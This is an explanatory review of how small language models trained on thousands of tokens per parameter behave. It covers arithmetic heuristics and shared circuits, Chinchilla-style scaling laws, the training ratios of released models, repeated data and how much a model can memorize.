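# Small language models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter: does heavy training produce shared mechanisms or denser storage?

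## The question: one general method or many stored rules

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and computes the probability of every possible next token using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. People loosely call a model small if it has at most a few billion parameters. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a computer feeds the model batches of text, mostly from the web. After each batch, it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The loss measures prediction error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

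Many neural networks train on the same data repeatedly. Language models mostly do not, because developers have enough text to show nearly all of it once. This is called single-epoch pretraining, where an epoch is one full pass through the data. Storing a sentence word for word doesn't help if the sentence never appears again. A model does better on new text by learning what the sentence shares with other text, such as a spelling, a fact that many pages repeat, or a rule of grammar. This kind of learning can come late. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) followed five grammatical phenomena through pretraining and found that correct use on new sentences lagged behind in all five. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reported a similar lag in a 7-billion-parameter model, at different times for different groups of data.

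Chinchilla's rule of thumb, from 2022, is that a fixed training budget is best used at about twenty tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers of small models deliberately train far past this point because the resulting models reach a low loss and need little compute to run. This is called overtraining, and it is different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on anything else. Many small open models have now been trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, and it is not obvious what the later thousands do in a network of fixed size. The network might learn general mechanisms that each handle many cases, or it might only store more narrow rules in the same weights.

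Telling one general method from many stored rules takes some vocabulary for the inside of a model. A model's layers contain neurons, units that each output a number, and together these numbers make up the model's internal activity. A feature is a direction in this activity that stands for something recognizable in the input, such as "this is French". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a direction as a feature only if it correlates with the thing it stands for and turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which several features are packed into the same neurons. A circuit is the set of model parts that together carry out one identifiable task.

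A heuristic is a rule of thumb inside a model that works on a narrow set of inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many of them in Llama-3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model. One neuron becomes active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it makes 158 slightly more likely. Other neurons that respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits do the same, and their combined effect produces the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough for correct arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to a recognizable rule. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both a table of memorized sums and the procedure children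 learn at school.

### One adder or three sets of rules

Suppose a model must add numbers written in digits (44 + 22), in English words (forty-four plus twenty-two) and in program code. It can store a separate set of partial rules for each format. If each set takes 40 units of storage (all figures here are invented), three sets take 120. Alternatively, it can store one adder that works on quantities, with a small converter for each format that turns the input into a quantity. If the adder takes 70 units and each converter takes 10, the total is 70 + 3 × 10 = 100 units, 20 fewer than the separate sets.

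Whether the adder saves capacity depends on the number of formats. For one format, the rules take 40 units and the adder with its converter takes 80. For two formats, the figures are 80 and 90. With F formats, rule sets of size R, an adder of size A and converters of size K, the adder takes less capacity when F × R > A + F × K, or F > A / (R − K). Here A / (R − K) is 70 / 30, or about 2.3, so the adder takes less capacity from three formats on, and each further format adds 30 units to the saving. A model with spare capacity can store all three rule sets without loss, but a model with exactly 100 units for arithmetic cannot, because the rule sets take 120.

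The model could also keep one set of rules and put the three converters in front of it, which needs 40 + 30 = 70 units, fewer than either the separate rules or the adder. But the rules cover only a limited range of numbers, whereas the adder handles numbers of any length. If 40 units of rules cover sums up to a thousand and every further range needs another 40, then with two ranges the shared rules need 110 units and the adder still needs 100. Reuse across formats and generality across numbers are therefore separate gains, and a model can make one without the other.

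Real models seem to come closest to the shared rules. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the late-layer neurons by their effect on the answer in each format. The top 50 to 100 neurons per layer overlapped most across formats, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. But the shared neurons were familiar heuristics that detect ranges, remainders and digit patterns. The experiment covered only answers below a thousand, and it provides little evidence about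 the converters because it did not alter the earlier layers or the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text).

Much of the trouble probably lies in the converters. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sums with every number spelled out. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent in digits, 36.4 percent in English words, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian. For each format, they compared the 1 percent of units that mattered most with the same model's set for digits. The units in both sets, as a share of all units in either, came to 0.145 for English and about half that for Spanish and Italian. Two random sets would overlap by about 0.005, so the sharing is real, but the shared units make up only about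 a quarter of the English set. Models with more overlap did better in English (a correlation of 0.75), and a model that did not engage its digit circuit on a spelled-out problem almost always got it wrong. The two experiments fit together if these models have one working set of rules and often fail to route words into it. De Varda and colleagues caution that they know which units two formats share but not what those units compute.

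Some results also fall between one general method and many stored rules. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. A units group used for every sum is more orderly than a loose collection of rules. But the groups work independently, whereas in schoolbook addition the carry links each column to the next.

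### The sharing view and the packing view

People who hold the sharing view argue that web text contains far more regularities than a small network has room for. Separate rules for special cases compete for the same weights, so a mechanism that covers many cases frees room to lower the loss elsewhere. Over a long run, this compression pressure should make a small model replace separate heuristics with shared mechanisms. They don't expect everything to merge, since facts such as the capital of Peru can't be derived from a rule. Barron and White (2025) make the core argument in *Too Big to Think*, that a model unable to store all its examples is biased towards the simpler patterns behind them. In their toy test, a network of about 1,500 parameters solved the four single-digit problems that they had held back from training, while three larger networks failed on all four. But on problems with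 numbers from 10 to 19, the small network got no additions right and only 4.75 percent of subtractions. It had also trained repeatedly on 196 short lines, unlike a model that makes a single pass through web text.

The packing view is that further training stores more heuristics, or more useful ones, in the same weights. Training improves a model in small steps, which favours heuristics because a slightly better one is nearly always one step away, while a general mechanism may not help until most of it is in place. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues studied fit this view. They accumulated gradually towards the final set and already explained most of the model's arithmetic early in training, with no sign of a different method taking over. The view is compatible with capable small models, because many rules combined can look a great deal like reasoning, which is a central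 point of the LessWrong post *maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*.

That post also concedes that almost any computation, even an adder, can be split into simple local functions if enough of them are allowed, so "it is all heuristics" rules nothing out. One commenter proposed limits that would make the claim testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it. For overtrained models, it is enough for the packing view to predict that extra training leaves the typical rule about as narrow as before. The sharing view needs an equally specific prediction, because almost any two related tasks show some overlap.

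Training can miss a more compact solution even when one exists. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on the same web text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that "apple" in one copy started with no connection to "apple" in another. The models had from 1.1 million to nearly a billion parameters and trained on 6 to 5,000 times Chinchilla's amount of text. Final loss rose with the number of vocabularies, as if the models were storing the language several times over. But when they gave matching words identical starting values, a model did as well as one with a single vocabulary. The weights could therefore hold a merged solution, but ordinary training did not find it. The test is harsh because real languages share names, numerals and loanwords that could help a model connect them, and Howe and Wingate deliberately removed such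 cues.

Small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter are a useful but imperfect test of whether limited capacity leads to general mechanisms. A parameter holds only a few bits, so at 2,000 tokens per parameter a model cannot store the text itself, and if scarcity ever forces general mechanisms, it should do so here. But a longer run increases the pressure on a fixed number of parameters while also adding examples and update steps, which a shared mechanism might need in order to form. Training a larger model on the same text would help separate these causes, because it would get the same examples and update steps with less scarcity.

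### Three meanings of compression

Both sides talk about compression, and the word causes much confusion. In its plainest sense, a model compresses when it uses fewer bits of its weights to store each thing it has learned. A model can do this without changing its mechanisms. For example, if a developer rounds every weight to a coarser value and the answers stay the same, the model holds the same heuristics in fewer bits.

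*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes a different effect, in which a model's internal activity discards detail of the input. The paper estimates how much the activity reveals about the tokens the model has read and how much about the tokens to come. In OLMo2 7B, an open model, pretraining first increased the information in the activity and then slowly removed what did not help with prediction. Models below 7 billion parameters struggled to reach this later stage. Their difficulty is not by itself evidence against the sharing view, because discarding detail and sharing mechanisms need not go together. For example, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 discards the exact operands but is still a narrow rule.

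Compression can also mean reusing one mechanism across tasks, as in the sharing view. A mechanism can be reused without the activity losing detail. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It works on almost any text and passes on the copied token in full. Reuse also does not always save storage. For two formats, the adder above takes 90 units and the separate rules take 80.

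### Where the two views differ

If training pressure builds shared mechanisms, copies of the same knowledge should merge as tokens per parameter rise, whereas they can persist indefinitely if training only packs storage more densely. Circuit overlap is harder to use as evidence. Measuring it once in a finished model settles little, because Naganna and colleagues found overlap among neurons that were themselves heuristics. It matters more whether overlap grows during training and whether the shared parts come to handle new cases.

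For rare skills, the answer depends on the skill. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added two invented tasks to the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. In small models, updates from common text erased what the model had learned from one rare example before the next appeared. Huang and colleagues argue that unlimited data would not fix this, though they did not test overtrained language models. Their tasks used randomly chosen tokens and had little in common with ordinary text, so small models would be expected to fail whether they learn general methods or store many rules. A rare variant of a common skill, such as addition written in Italian words, is a better test because a shared mechanism for addition would carry over to it.

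Facts such as capital cities must take up storage under either view. The Barron and White network that solved the held-out sums could recall only 8.2 percent of 50 capitals. The total harm from damaging the weights does not distinguish between the views either, because breaking a mechanism that does many jobs hurts all of them, and changing a weight that carries more heuristics also loses more.

| What to measure as tokens per parameter rise | Sharing view | Packing view | Same prediction? |
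|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated knowledge | Copies merge | Copies persist | No |
| Circuit overlap | Grows, and the shared parts handle new cases | Stays about level, and the shared parts remain narrow rules | No |
| Rare skills close to common ones | Improve along with the common skill | Wait for enough examples of their own | No |
| Rare skills unlike anything common | Small models fail to keep them | Small models fail to keep them | **Yes** |
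| Stored facts | Reach a ceiling that depends on model size | Reach a ceiling that depends on model size | **Yes** |
| Sensitivity to damage | Rises | Rises | **Yes** |

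## How far past twenty tokens per parameter small models are trained

Before 2022, developers used most of their growing computing power to train larger models and left the amount of training text almost unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Developers were following a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended using ten times as much computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

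Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice on more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a model twice as large gets half as much text. They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. Finally, they fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size and token count.

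All these methods led to nearly the same rule, that parameters and tokens should each grow roughly with the square root of compute, which keeps the ratio between them about constant. The figure of twenty comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion needs 205 billion. In their fitted formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. To check the rule, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

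Training on twenty tokens per parameter uses compute most efficiently, but a model with 1 billion parameters keeps improving after 20 billion tokens. Past that point, a larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. That matters less to a developer who needs a small model or will pay to run it for years.

### The cost of running a model

Inference, or running a finished model, takes about 2 × N operations per token for a model with N parameters, against 6 × N in training. Once a model has processed three tokens in use for every token it trained on, inference has used as much compute as training. A smaller model costs less to run on each token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size and token count that minimize combined training and inference compute at a given quality.

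In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by Chinchilla's rule and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model can match that quality if it trains on more text. By their compute formulas, the smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10²² operations in use. Its longer training adds roughly 0.7 × 10²², so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²², or 17 percent of the total.

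The best number of tokens per parameter depends on how much use the developer expects. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model over 100 billion tokens of use, the calculated optimum is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18 percent more text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, it is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text, which raises tokens per parameter about sixfold and saves 28 percent of total compute. The best ratio is higher when calculated from prices instead of operation counts, because a model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that generation uses 1 percent of a chip's capacity and training uses 50 percent.

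Some developers can't choose the size of their model. Liquid AI makes models for phones, cars and other devices, and its head of pre-training, Maxime Labonne, says in a conference talk, *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (2026), that memory determines a model's size before training begins. Developers can still improve the data and the training method, but the simplest thing left to increase is the token count.

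Training a tiny model for longer also takes relatively little compute. Liquid AI trained a model with 350 million parameters on 28 trillion tokens, which took about a tenth of Chinchilla's compute by the 6 × N × D formula. At twenty tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with about 22 billion parameters, which would be far too large for most phones.

### Whether small models keep improving

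Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. They found no plateau, although each further drop in loss took exponentially more tokens. They were testing a 2023 proposal by De Vries that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never match a compute-optimal model, however much text it saw. Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

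Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, made overtraining easier to plan. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, and left out any run that would have needed repeated text. They then plotted the part of the loss that better training could still remove against compute, on logarithmic scales. Models with the same ratio fell on a straight line, and a higher ratio shifted the line without changing its slope. Sardana and colleagues saw the same pattern from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter.

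Gadre and colleagues used this regularity to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from a handful of small runs. The large run took 300 times as much compute as all the small ones together. However, an overtrained model still has a higher loss than the best split of the same compute between parameters and tokens would give.

### Repeated sampling

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the developer gives up nothing. Users increasingly have a model attempt the same problem many times, a practice called repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5 percent, 27 attempts give a 75 percent chance of at least one correct answer. Questions differ in difficulty, and p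 is close to zero for some, so the paper also models how p varies across questions.

They fix two compute budgets, 6 × N × D for training and 2 × N × k for each token of an answer, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and k is the number of attempts at each question. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and make more attempts. In their main comparison, a model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and make 27 attempts at each question. A model with 901 million parameters could train on only about 5 tokens per parameter and make one attempt.

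On all eight test tasks, the best overtrained model beat the model that did best in a single attempt, with the same compute for training and for use. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters on six of the tasks. On simple reasoning questions written for the test by larger AI models, the overtrained model succeeded 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent for the other model. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the figures were 49.9 and 27.3 percent.

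Some of the other wins mean little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14 and 0.07 percent, so both models failed almost every question. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendations for larger ones are extrapolations. More fundamentally, a user benefits from 27 attempts only if something can pick out the correct one. A software test can do that for code, but someone who asks for a historical date has no such check.

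Companies have nevertheless used this argument. Labonne links Liquid AI's choice to this work and reports that, under the work's scaling laws, even 28 trillion training tokens is fewer than the optimal number for a model with 350 million parameters.

### Ratios of released models

The ratio has risen for large models too. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, lists BLOOM-176B at 2 tokens per parameter in 2022, Llama 2 70B at 29 in 2023 and Llama 3 70B at 214 in 2024. The very largest models stayed much closer to Chinchilla's ratio of about 20, with Llama 3.1 405B at 39.

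Small models have the highest ratios partly because developers often train a whole family on one dataset. Meta used the same 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, so the smaller model has ten times the ratio. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes Alibaba as saying that all Qwen3 models were trained on a dataset of 36 trillion tokens, and *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* lists sizes down to 0.6 billion parameters.

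Other developers deliberately choose long training runs for small models. According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 3, the 270-million-parameter version was trained on 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as the 1-billion-parameter version. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, describes its long runs in *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) and *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025). The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained a model with only 90 million parameters, described in *Falcon-H1-Tiny* (2026).

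Liquid AI's models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. The company extended pretraining from 10 to 28 trillion tokens for the models in *Introducing LFM2.5* and *LFM2.5-350M*. It trained the even smaller model in *LFM2.5-230M* on slightly more tokens per parameter than the 350M model. The model card for LFM2.5-2.6B lists 34 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Year reported | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla multiple | Source |
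|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 | Sardana and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 100 | Google DeepMind |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 190 | Hugging Face |
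| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | 320 | Ben Allal and colleagues |
| Falcon-H1-Tiny | 2026 | 90 million | 0.8 trillion | 8,900 | 440 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| SmolLM2 360M | 2025 | 360 million | 4 trillion | 11,100 | 560 | Ben Allal and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 600 | Ben Allal and colleagues |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2026 | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 12,600 | 630 | Liquid AI |
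| SmolLM2 135M | 2025 | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 | 740 | Ben Allal and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2025 | 270 million | 6 trillion | 22,200 | 1,100 | Google DeepMind |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2026 | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,300 | 1,200 | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 | Stanford CRFM |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 4,000 | Liquid AI |
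| LFM2.5-230M | 2026 | 230 million | 19 trillion | 82,600 | 4,100 | Liquid AI |

The Qwen3 ratio is less certain than the others because Alibaba's figure is the size of the dataset. The ratio is 60,000 tokens per parameter only if the smallest model went through that dataset exactly once.

Released models have been trained on far more tokens per parameter than were tested in the experiments that justified them. Sardana and colleagues stopped at 10,000 tokens per parameter, one eighth of the ratio for LFM2.5-350M, and the grid of models that Gadre and colleagues trained stopped at 640.

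Total parameter counts can overstate how much room a model has. Labonne reports that embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, take up 63 percent of the parameters of Gemma 3 270M. The remaining layers have only about 100 million parameters, so their ratio is closer to 60,000 tokens per parameter than to the whole model's 22,000. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning (cutting parts out of) an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained it on 9 trillion tokens with a larger model as teacher. Its nominal ratio of 9,000 leaves out what the parent model had already learned, so it isn't comparable to the ratios of models that started from random weights.

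### Ratios and multiples

Papers sometimes confuse tokens per parameter with the Chinchilla multiple, which is twenty times smaller. In their review of earlier models, Roberts and colleagues give the recommended ratio as roughly 20, then describe Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times that ratio. But 2 trillion tokens over 7 billion parameters is 286 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommendation. They make the same mistake with Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, giving multiples of 857 and 889 instead of about 43 and 44. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which they report in tokens per parameter.

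Tokens per parameter are easy to confuse with multiples of Chinchilla's rule, partly because Gadre and colleagues call the number of tokens per parameter a "token multiplier". They use the two figures consistently, however, and describe their model with a token multiplier of 640 as "32× over-trained".

### Repeated text

A token count also doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Epoch AI assumes a single pass through the data for some models because their developers do not say otherwise. Its notes on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B leave open whether the last trillion of the 9 trillion training tokens was new data or the start of a second pass.

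SmolLM2 allows a better estimate because Ben Allal and colleagues published the size of each dataset and the mixture at each training stage. They describe the 11 trillion training tokens as approximately two epochs, and the datasets add up to about 5.6 trillion. DCLM supplies 3.8 trillion and FineWeb-Edu 1.3 trillion, both from filtered web pages, and the remaining half a trillion is mostly code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. About half of the training tokens were therefore new text, which lowers the ratio from 6,500 tokens per parameter to about 3,300 distinct tokens per parameter. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because both web collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and may share pages.

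Training repeated some datasets much more than others. The mixtures imply nearly four passes through FineWeb-Edu and about four through StarCoderData, the main code dataset, but only about one through DCLM. Between 6 and 8 trillion tokens of training, 5 percent of the mixture came from OpenWebMath, a mathematics dataset of 12 billion tokens, which works out to about eight passes in that stage alone.

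SmolLM2's pretraining is close to single-epoch for most of its text. But the math dataset OpenWebMath, which has about 7 tokens per parameter, was used repeatedly, so storing some of it verbatim could have lowered the loss.

The models with the highest ratios may have been trained on more repeated data. Labonne's figure of 28 trillion is a count of training tokens, not distinct tokens, and it is five times the total that Ben Allal and colleagues collected.

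The Technology Innovation Institute deliberately repeats text in training, on the theory that small models forget it between repetitions. Its researchers measured the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model, late in training, on text from earlier in the same run. The loss was lower than on new text, but the gap was smaller for text that had appeared longer ago. They estimated that the model largely forgets individual passages after about 100 billion tokens, or 500 billion to be cautious. If this window shrinks in proportion to model size, a model with 100 million parameters forgets them after about 5 billion.

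For Falcon-H1-Tiny, the researchers mixed example conversations into pretraining and repeated some sources more than 100 times over 800 billion tokens. A source repeated 100 times at even intervals returns every 8 billion tokens, which is outside the estimated window. The researchers call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous study, and their measurement comes from a model nearly eighty times larger. If they are right, repeating a source should cause little memorization in a tiny model, but it also adds no new regularities for the model to learn.

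## What scaling laws and storage limits predict

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs separates the loss caused by too few parameters from the loss caused by too little training, so it gives some idea of how much a model can still improve when trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Other researchers have measured how many bits a parameter can store, which shows how crowded a small model is. Concluding that crowding leads to shared mechanisms requires a further argument, which has a gap.

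### The loss law

The law is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N and D are the parameter and token counts, as before, and the other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which would still often be unsure of the next word because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A / N^a, is the amount by which a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of that ideal. The data term, B / D^b, remains because training stops after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The size and data terms together are the avoidable loss.

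The original constants came from an optimizer that stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published plot by reading the colour of each point, and fitted the formula again. The old constants had implied an optimum near 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself trained on 20. The new ones agree with Chinchilla:

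L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest SmolLM2, N^0.3478 is about 1,623, so the size term is 482.01 / 1,623 = 0.297. At 34 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, D^0.3658 is about 7,119 and the data term is 0.293. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.297 + 0.293 = 2.407. The two terms are almost equal because a compute-optimal run balances them. If one were much larger, shifting compute towards reducing it would lower the loss.

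At 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter, the data term falls to 0.035 while the size term stays at 0.297, giving a predicted loss of 2.150. The longer run uses 324 times as much compute and cuts the data term by 88 percent, which raises the size term's share of the avoidable loss from half to 89 percent. Unlimited further text would lower the loss by another 0.035, whereas doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.064.

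This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) uses one third for both. With those exponents, 324 times as much text shrinks the data term by a factor of 6.9, from 0.293 to 0.043.

The size term, however, describes what ordinary training achieves at a given size, not a physical limit. It therefore includes loss from capacity that the model wastes as well as from capacity that it lacks. Howe and Wingate's models with several vocabularies wasted capacity this way, since the same networks reached a lower loss from a better starting point.

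### Very long runs

A scaling-law fit can wrongly divide the loss between model size and data. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, data grows in proportion to model size, so the size and data terms shrink together. If their exponents are equal, the terms merge into one, and no number of such runs can separate them. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested this on models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3 percent of comparisons, fits from a full grid of sizes and token counts predicted unseen runs better than fits from twelve fixed ratios.

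They also screened 24 published sets of runs and found that 13 constrained the split only weakly. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, which covered 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, passed the screen. The split is therefore reasonably secure between those ratios, but 6,500 tokens per parameter is 19 times the top of that range.

Sardana and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs four times, first using only runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones. The curve became flatter as they included more long runs. The table applies four sets of constants to the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Sardana and colleagues report their exponents to only two decimals, so their rows are approximate. Their losses are also not comparable with the others because they used different data and a different architecture.

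| Constants from | E | Size term | Data term at 34 billion tokens | Data term at 11 trillion tokens | Size term's share of avoidable loss at 11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 89% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 79% |
| Sardana and colleagues, runs up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.17 | 1.31 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 72% |
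| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 88% |

The last two rows both give a total loss of about 2.60 at 34 billion tokens. The constants from short runs predict that loss will fall by 0.59 by 11 trillion tokens, while the constants from all runs predict a fall of 0.31. Short runs therefore overstate the gain from the extra text by nearly a factor of two.

The fitted value of E changes from 0.17 to 1.45 depending on which runs a researcher includes. The unpredictability of text can't depend on that choice, so the formula's terms match their descriptions only loosely. None of the fitted curves matched the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and Sardana and colleagues conclude that the formula is too inflexible to cover small and large models together. In all four rows, though, most of the avoidable loss that remains after a long run comes from the model's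 limited size.

If a small model replaced separate rules with shared mechanisms late in training, that would free capacity, and its loss should fall faster than short runs predict. In these experiments, loss fell more slowly than predicted. This is evidence against a large late reorganization, but not against a gradual one, which would already be part of the smooth curve. The evidence is also limited because only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

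### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures storage by compression. A token that a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts a passage well can encode it in few bits. But a model that correctly predicts the answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" in its training text may have memorized that line or may be able to calculate the answer.

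To separate memorization from generalization, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general pattern of the data. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model (invented figures). The trained model has then memorized 50 bits of the passage. If it does no better than the reference model, it has memorized nothing. Knowledge of the general pattern counts as generalization.

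They began with random text, which has no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. Models learned small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total number of stored bits stopped rising. This limit was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

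The plateau is a lower bound on storage capacity, because gradient descent may not find the densest way to store data. Reaching it also took a lot of repetition. One model trained on 8 million sequences, with about 250 passes over each, had stored only a little over half as much by the end of training as it did on smaller datasets.

They then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text, measuring memorization against a much larger reference model. Memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model was full, then fell. Loss on unseen text worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent.

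Another test gave the models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they could complete it. Models trained on very small datasets always could, while those trained on the largest completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from general prediction. The full models still memorized some passages, though. Of the 20 passages that one model had memorized most, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although its training text was mainly English. It could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

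Other measurements give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range for facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in small models built for modular arithmetic. Training length explains part of the variation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

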